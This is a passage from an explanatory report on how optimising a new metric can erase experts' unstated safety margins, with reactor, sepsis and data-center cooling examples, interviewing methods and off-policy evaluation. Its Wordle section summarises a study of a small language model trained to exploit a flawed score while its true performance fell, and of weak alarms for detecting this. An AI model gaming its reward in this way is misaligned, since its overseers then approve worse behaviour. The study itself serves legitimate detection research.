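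People also describe the official rule instead of what they do. Hoffman cites many observations of process control engineers departing from required procedures to get their work done. In another of his examples, a weather forecaster predicted when fog would lift by counting the visible floors of downtown buildings. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10 a.m., no pilot would take off until after lunch. That rule was valuable, but nobody would put it in a formal procedure. An interviewer who asked how the forecaster predicted fog in general might well have heard about the approved methods.

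Interviewers are usually advised to ask about specific cases rather than ask general questions. An operator who goes through last Tuesday's batch minute by minute will find it hard to substitute the manual for what happened. This approach is less effective against invented reasons, because Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were explaining a specific choice they had just made. Interviewers can reduce that risk by asking mainly what the expert saw and did, which other records can often confirm, and less about why. There is also some evidence that experts provide useful information in such interviews. Zehnder and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which training based on cognitive task analysis improved learning by 0.87 standard deviations, a large effect.

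When an objective is hidden, interviewing an expert can be valuable even if the expert's explanation is wrong. Once an operator has mentioned purity, the plant can heat a small batch to 190 °C in a laboratory and test whether the heat reduces purity, whatever the operator's real motive was.

### Objectives learned from clinical notes

Experts also explain themselves in writing as part of their work. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to replace the usual hand-written reward with one learned from discharge summaries, in which doctors describe a patient's illness, treatment and recovery. They used 25,370 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV.

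A language model read each summary and scored the patient's course from 1 (a sudden death that treatment might have prevented) to 5 (a good recovery). It also rated how much the summary revealed about sepsis treatment. Three clinicians scored 150 of the summaries independently, and the model agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with each other. The researchers then paired patients with different scores and trained a network to give each treatment step a reward $r$, so that the better course in each pair had the higher total $R$. The underlying formula is

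$$P(i \text{ better than } j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}, \qquad R_i = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t).$$

Pairs counted more if their scores were further apart and their summaries were more relevant. The next table shows how strongly each reward's total for a patient correlated with three outcomes.

| Reward | Days alive without organ support | Death in hospital | Condition at discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
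| Learned from summaries | 0.48 | −0.57 | 0.59 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | −0.64 | 0.41 |
| Organ function and lactate | 0.30 | −0.63 | 0.40 |
| General warning score | 0.22 | −0.48 | 0.41 |

The reward learned from the summaries tracked recovery better than the other rewards did, but it tracked death slightly less well than two of them. When Tan and colleagues shuffled the scores among patients before training, the correlations almost vanished. They also trained a treatment policy on each reward. Patients whose doctors had acted more like the policy trained on this reward needed less organ support and came out of shock sooner. Similarity to this policy was linked to survival about as strongly as similarity to the policies trained on the other rewards. The pattern was similar but weaker in 4,404 patients from Amsterdam.

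Part of the advantage is built in, because the model's instructions included considering where patients went after discharge, which is also the basis of the third outcome. Doctors give the sickest patients the most treatment, which weakens the comparison of policies just as it weakens the AI Clinician's comparison of doses and deaths. Tan and colleagues adjusted for several measures of severity and describe the results as associations rather than effects.

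The method also reveals less about doctors' aims than it might seem to. The researchers defined the five scores, and the summaries supplied the facts. Under those definitions, a dying patient whose doctors focused on comfort can score no higher than 3, however good that care was. But the model's instructions also mention hospice and comfort-only care, and summaries sometimes record this, so they could help identify the comfort-care patients who Ren and Liao suspected were distorting their sepsis model. A line such as "ran cool, pump noisy" in a plant's shift handover would be just as useful.

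### Language models as interviewers

Interviews take hours of skilled work, so researchers have begun to test whether language models can conduct them. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini et al., 2025) describes an agent that asks employees about a company's data table, criticizes its own description of the table, and decides whom to ask next. In 864 simulations, its success rate at recovering all the relevant knowledge was 94.9%, and it often succeeded by following one employee's suggestion to talk to another. The researchers used language models as the employees and gave them the facts as text, so the result concerns relational knowledge scattered among people who can each state their part of it.

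Trials with people show more modest results. *AInterviewer* (2026) randomly assigned participants to chat with a language model or a trained human interviewer. The model gathered more text in total, mainly because it took less time to write its questions. Answers to the human interviewers scored slightly higher for specificity (3.8 against 3.5), but the difference could be due to chance. *Can AI interview?* (2026) found that participants skipped more questions when the interviewer was a model, possibly because refusing a machine is less awkward. The human interviewers were trained but not expert, and the researchers say the results don't show that a model can replace an expert.

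In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 43 of 66 respondents said the model had kept the interview on topic, while 13 complained of repetitive questions and nine of superficiality. The researchers warn that the model's summaries may omit or alter details. They also advise against relying on such interviews alone when people need to discuss diagrams, screenshots or code. This limitation matters for a plant, where operators would need to look at temperature charts. These trials measured the amount of text, its quality and people's impressions of the interview, but not how many of an expert's unstated rules the model recovered, which the cricothyrotomy study did measure for human interviewers.

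### Asking about disagreements

Interviewers can use the log to decide what to ask. Engineers could run the tuned model on old situations, find the cases where its choice differs most from the expert's, and ask experts what would have gone wrong if they had made the model's choice. These cases show which habits tuning would remove. Hoffman's standard questions include a more general one about times when the expert's judgment conflicted with the data or equipment.

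Tan and colleagues already calculate a suitable measure, although they use it to study outcomes. If the policy's choice differs from the doctor's by $d_{\text{fluid}}$ dose levels for fluid and $d_{\text{vaso}}$ for vasopressors, the disagreement at that step is

$$d = \sqrt{d_{\text{fluid}}^2 + d_{\text{vaso}}^2},$$

and a patient's score is the average over all steps. For interviews, the largest single disagreement may be more useful, since an average can hide one decision that a doctor would find alarming.

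The reactor example shows how much this can help. Suppose the tuned model recommends 190 °C for every batch, so it disagrees most with the operators about the coldest batches. In a log of 1,000 batches, pump trouble affects about ten. Ten batches picked at random would probably include none of these, but the ten coldest would include about four. An interviewer who asked about the ten coldest would very likely hear about the pump, provided the operators could remember. Asking about recent batches and showing the operators temperature charts and handover notes would help them remember. For emergency care of newborns, Zehnder and colleagues suggest prompting staff with recordings from eye-tracking glasses, which show where they were looking.

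The experts should see the two options without being told which one came from the model, and the difference between the options should be small in some cases. Otherwise they may defend their colleagues. For each case, the interviewer can ask what would go wrong under either option and what would have to change to make it acceptable. The second question can help tell a real concern from a habit, since someone who is only following habit may be unable to name such a change.

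Sometimes the expert will say that the recorded decision was a mistake. A calm review can catch errors caused by fatigue, but it isn't always more reliable than the original decision. Kleinberg and colleagues point to research showing that people's automatic responses can beat their deliberate ones when conditions are fairly predictable and they have had a lot of practice. If several operators reject on review a choice that they all make at the controls, the plant has reason to test that choice before deciding whether to remove it.

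Disagreements between the model and the experts reveal only the limits that optimizing the new metric tends to violate. A model tuned for yield avoids the low temperatures that would crack the reactor's seals, so none of the interview cases would involve that risk. If the plant later retrains the model to save energy, the engineers will need a new list of disagreements and new interviews.

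## How can a retrained model be tested and limited before it acts?

Even good interviews miss some of a plant's limits. Engineers can test a retrained model against old records before it controls anything, then restrict what it may do on site.

### Two ways to estimate performance from a log

Off-policy evaluation, which produced the AI Clinician's estimated value, can work in two ways. Importance sampling gives each logged run a weight. If the new policy $\pi$ would take a logged action twice as often as the behavior policy $\pi_\beta$ did, that action counts double. Over a run of several decisions, the weights multiply:

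$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i R_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_\beta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})},$$

where $R_i$ is the total reward of run $i$. The estimate becomes unreliable when a few runs carry most of the weight. Analysts measure this with the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single run has all the weight.

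For the reactor, the action is the temperature of a batch. If the new policy raises the target by $\delta$ °C but keeps the usual 2 °C variation around it, the effective sample size in a large log is a fraction $e^{-\delta^2/4}$ of the full sample.

| New target | Effective share of the log | Effective sample size of 1,000 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 177 °C | 78% | 779 |
| 178 °C | 37% | 368 |
| 180 °C | 1.8% | 18 |
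| 182 °C | 0.01% | too small to use |

The effective share falls much faster in longer runs. If a run had 18 separate temperature settings and the new policy set each one degree hotter, the effective share would be $0.78^{18}$, or about 1%.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids these weights by learning to predict the total future reward of each action:

1. Start with a rough prediction $Q_0$, such as zero everywhere.
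2. For each logged step, calculate a target: the recorded reward plus the discounted value of what the new policy would do next, $r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q_k(s',a')$.
3. Fit a new prediction $Q_{k+1}$ to these targets.
4. Repeat until the predictions settle, then average them over the starting situations, using the actions the new policy would choose.

*Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (Spear, Pope and Sebire, 2026) reports that AI researchers now favor this method because it had small errors in large simulation studies. But it gives estimates even where the log has no data, without any built-in warning. With one decision per batch, the method amounts to fitting a curve of yield against temperature, and a straight line predicts a yield of 90% at 190 °C.

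### Accurate estimates of the wrong quantity

At a target of 178 °C, off-policy evaluation has an effective sample of 368 batches and correctly estimates a yield of 84%, one point better than the operators achieve. However, the failure rate rises about tenfold, which even a perfect estimate of yield would not show. Off-policy evaluation is most accurate for small departures from the log, but these are enough to remove a safety margin.

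The effective sample size would collapse just as severely at the plant where heat does no harm, so a collapse isn't a reliable sign of danger either.

Recording purity would be of limited help, because most logs of 1,000 batches contain no failures to reweight. The failure rate estimated from any of those logs would be zero at every new target.

### Checking whether the comparison is fair

Importance sampling requires the probability that the experts would take each action, which analysts usually have to estimate. Covariate balance is a check on those estimates. If analysts weight each case by 1 divided by the probability of the action it received, groups that received different actions should have the same average of every recorded variable. For a variable $x$, a yes-or-no action $A$ and an estimated probability $\hat e$ of choosing yes, this means

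$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathbb{1}(A=1)\,x}{\hat e} - \frac{\mathbb{1}(A=0)\,x}{1-\hat e}\right] = 0.$$

The check can reveal a hidden objective if the relevant variable is in the database but not in the analyst's model. Suppose an analyst uses only measurements of the raw material to predict which batches get the stabilizer. After weighting, none of the treated batches would be for customers who can't tolerate the residue, and too many of the untreated batches would be. The analyst would have a reason to ask the operators about those customers.

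A balance test can't detect confounding by a variable that nobody recorded, because a model that correctly predicts treatment from the recorded variables will balance those variables, whatever else the experts knew. Spear and colleagues nevertheless describe balance as a test for hidden confounding as well as for a faulty model.

They applied the check to sepsis records prepared much like the AI Clinician's. On test data, weighting improved the balance for only the first two of up to 18 four-hour steps. When they considered only the five fluid levels instead of all 25 dose combinations, the improvement lasted four steps. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible treatment sequences. With 25 combinations, three steps allow 15,625 sequences, nearly as many as the 17,083 admissions from which the AI Clinician learned.

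Over long sequences, two standard remedies for extreme weights, capping them and dividing them by their average, gave patients nearly equal weights. The analysts were then in effect looking at the unweighted data again, even though weighting appeared to improve the balance throughout the patient's stay. Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies are biased or the check is too noisy for such long sequences. In both cases, they argue, nobody can call the results statistically robust.

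The four-hour steps can cause a separate error, because hospital staff don't act on a fixed schedule. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) tested regular time steps in a navigation task and a simulator of diabetes patients. The regular steps made policies perform significantly worse in live use, and standard off-policy evaluation could fail to detect this. A related simulated trial, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, concludes that analysts can't detect the weakness when they put the evaluation data on the same artificial schedule.

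A plant that stores hourly averages could have the same problem. If an operator hears the pump at 2:10, lowers the target at 2:15 and sees the temperature swing at 2:30, all three events fall in one row. The lower target might then look like the cause of the swing.

### Training on deliberately wrong rewards

The experiments that trained simulated robots on wrong rewards also suggest a way to measure how much the new metric influences a policy. Engineers can train the same algorithm on the same log, first with the real metric and then with each of several wrong ones, and compare the resulting policies. If the policies are nearly identical, the log and the training method determine the behavior, and the new metric is unlikely to have removed any hidden objectives. If they differ widely, the metric mainly determines the behavior.

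A reactor policy confined to the logged temperatures would choose about 182 °C when rewarded for yield and about 170 °C when rewarded for low yield. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$, the average temperatures would be 178 °C and 174 °C. Settings that the operators hold almost constant would differ much less between the two policies, so the engineers would know to ask about the reactor temperature first.

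This test doesn't require anyone to know the hidden objective, but for the same reason it can't show which end of the range is dangerous, if either is.

### An attempted alarm for reward hacking

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, an August 2026 LessWrong post, described a small test of off-policy evaluation as an alarm for reward hacking. The author trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, to play Wordle, in which a player guesses a hidden five-letter word and learns after each guess which letters are correct and whether they are in the right place. This version had only 156 possible words, so the author could calculate exact probabilities. The main flawed score gave more credit for a correct letter in the wrong place than for one in the right place. A separate true score rewarded solving the puzzle in fewer guesses.

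Seven attempts to produce hacking by training directly on flawed scores failed, and some produced better players. In the early attempts, exploiting the score earned only 0.03 to 0.04 points more than playing well. When the author raised that advantage to about 1.2 points, the model began to drag out its games partway through training but had stopped by the end. A flawed score may do little harm when playing well is nearly the best way to raise it, but in the reactor every extra degree adds half a point of yield.

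To get policies that did exploit the score, the author had the model imitate a scripted player that pursued that score. One of these policies shows why engineers should track unrewarded variables before and after tuning. Its flawed score rose from 0.390 to 0.527, and the share of games it solved rose from 53.0% to 64.5%. But it took more guesses, and its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. An engineer who checked only the flawed score and the share of games solved would have missed this decline and approved the policy.

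Such comparisons should use the same cases before and after. An earlier policy seemed to lose 0.051 points of true score, but the versions of the model had played games with different hidden words. Two repetitions with matched words gave changes of −0.002 and +0.002, and the author withdrew the claim that the policy was hacking.

For the off-policy evaluation, the author logged 2,000 games by a competent policy that picked a random word 15% of the time. The author decided in advance to distrust any estimate with an effective sample size below 5% of the log.

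| Policy evaluated | Effective share of the log | Guesses the logged policy would almost never choose |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless variant | 64% | 5% |
| Trained on a flawed score without becoming a hacker | 48% | 2% |
| Worse player | 12% | 12% |
| Much better player | 3% | 1% |
| Three policies that exploited the score | 0% | 15% to 16% |

When the effective sample was above the 5% threshold, the estimates of the flawed score were within about 0.015 of the real values. The method could therefore have rejected the worse player without a live test. The effective sample collapsed for all three hackers, but it also fell below the threshold for the much better player. The author then compared one hacker with a harmless policy whose weights varied about as much. None of six statistics met the criterion, set in advance, for detecting hacking rather than how far a policy departed from the logged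 decisions.

The last column separated the harmful policies from the others. The author warns that an exploit made of familiar moves might not stand out there. A reactor policy that aims for 178 °C would be such an exploit. The experiment also used a single random seed, and all the hackers exploited the same flawed score.

### Writing down the limits of a cooling plant

Industrial trials, including years of work on cooling, show how engineers set limits in practice. Google reported in 2016 that recommendations from neural networks had cut its cooling energy by 40%, but critics objected that the claim lacked peer review and reproducibility, as *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes.

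*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a better documented effort by DeepMind, Google and the building-management company Trane. The team ran trials at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, their controller chose 12 settings for the plant that chills water for cooling. The reward was based only on energy use, so the team had to express every other concern as a limit.

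Facility managers could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list all their limits in exact terms. After many discussions, the team arrived at 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the resulting measurements. One limit was that chillers should not switch on and off more than once every two hours. Rewarding a controller only for saving energy would not lead it to follow this limit unless switching used extra energy.

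The controller considered only actions that met the first set of limits. For the second set, several neural networks predicted what each action $a$ would do, and the controller kept the action only if

$$\mu(a) + \alpha\,\sigma(a) \le u,$$

where $\mu$ is the average prediction, $\sigma$ measures the networks' disagreement, $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution and $u$ is the limit. It then usually chose the remaining action with the best energy forecast, again allowing for disagreement. The rule creates a safety margin, but not quite the kind that operators keep. The networks will tend to disagree less as data accumulate, while the reactor's temperature will still vary by 2 °C.

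Some faults in the limits appeared only once the controller was running. The limits sometimes conflicted and left no allowed action. They also forbade useful actions that the old rule-based controller had taken, and the old controller had sometimes broken the written limits. The team worked with Trane to correct these faults. People notice overly cautious limits like these because the controller stops or the savings shrink, but a missing limit may produce no such sign until something goes wrong.

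The old controller also followed fixed rules, so many settings hardly varied in its log, and the networks learned to predict energy use from other measurements while ignoring the settings. Their ordinary prediction errors still looked fine, so Luo and colleagues wrote tests based on a few dozen known relationships, much like the audits of sepsis models. One test took a situation with two chillers running, changed it to one, and checked whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected. The combined test result became the main criterion for deploying a new model. To teach the networks some of the remaining relationships, the team trained them only on data from the new controller, although the old one had produced about ten times as much.

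The new controller alternated with the old one, usually day by day, for three months at each site. After adjustment for weather and cooling demand, it used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It met the limits about as often as the old controller did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* counts this as two live experiments rather than a lasting rollout.

### Four cooling units, then all of them

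A later trial used offline RL in a working data center in China. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy on records from the existing controllers, which people had tuned conservatively to prevent overheating. The policy set the fan speeds and water valves of the cooling units in two server rooms. The center's operator at first let it control four of the 11 units in a room, then six, then all 11.

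The reward included charges for fan power, open valves and high temperatures in the aisles that supply air to the servers. After consulting engineers on site, the researchers added a charge for high temperatures in the air leaving each cooling unit. Each temperature charge is proportional to

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,T-\rho}\right),$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $\rho$ the threshold. Before weighting, this comes to 0.05 at three degrees below the threshold, 0.69 at the threshold and 3.05 at three degrees above. The policy therefore has a reason to keep some distance from the threshold, but a large enough energy saving could still justify crossing it.

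Over more than 2,000 hours in 2024, the policy saved 14% to 21% and broke no safety or operating limit. The highest savings, 21% in one room and 20% in the other, come from comparing autumn runs with a few hours of conventional control in May, so other changes may have contributed. The savings include only the electricity used by the cooling units, not by the chillers that supply their water. A policy could therefore raise the measured savings by slowing the fans and using more cold water. The penalty for open valves discourages this, but only if its size reflects the electricity the chillers use.

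Correcting unsafe actions after the policy chooses them may protect limits better than penalizing them through the reward. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a system that combined imitation training with such corrections. The system had far fewer temperature violations than an approach that relied on the reward, and it still saved substantial power.

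### What each safeguard would miss

Engineers can first run a model in shadow mode, in which it receives live data and makes recommendations while the existing controller still runs the system. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centers, proposes this step after tests in a simulator and on a physical rig, and before a gradual handover. If a reactor model recommended 190 °C in shadow mode, engineers would see it immediately, but they would not learn what happens at 190 °C because the operators would still be running the batch at 176 °C.

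Because the model's decisions aren't carried out in shadow mode, this kind of test hides errors that build up when a model acts on the results of its own decisions. The simulated drone that copied recorded flights almost perfectly but then failed every mission would probably have done very well in shadow mode. A trial can also miss rare precautions. If pump trouble affects one batch in 100, a trial of 50 batches has about a 60% chance of including no such batch.

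Hard limits enforce only the constraints someone has written down, and they don't preserve a margin below the limit. If the plant blocks targets above 180 °C, a model tuned for yield will set the target to exactly 180 °C, and 1.4% of batches will fail. A fixed limit also doesn't adjust when conditions change, and with contaminated raw material, about one batch in eight would fail at that target.

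Giving the model authority in stages limits the damage from a mistake, but a short stage may not reveal the mistake. If the plant first lets the model raise the target to 178 °C for 100 batches, there is about a four-in-five chance that none will fail. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 batches without a failure. If nobody tests purity, every stage will look like a success, because yield rises each time. A short stage would also miss slow damage, such as fouling. In a server room, the units still under conventional control might compensate for the model's mistakes until the model controls every unit.

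A person or an older controller can also take over. The commercial cooling system returned control to the existing rules when it had no safe action left, but it could detect danger only through the limits people had set. A human operator can respond to a pump sound that no sensor records, but only if the operator is close enough to hear it and has time to act. If the plant tests purity after a batch ends, taking over can't save that batch. If the model was already running the reactor at 190 °C, the operator takes over when it is ten degrees past the purity limit, which the operators' own practice was designed to avoid.
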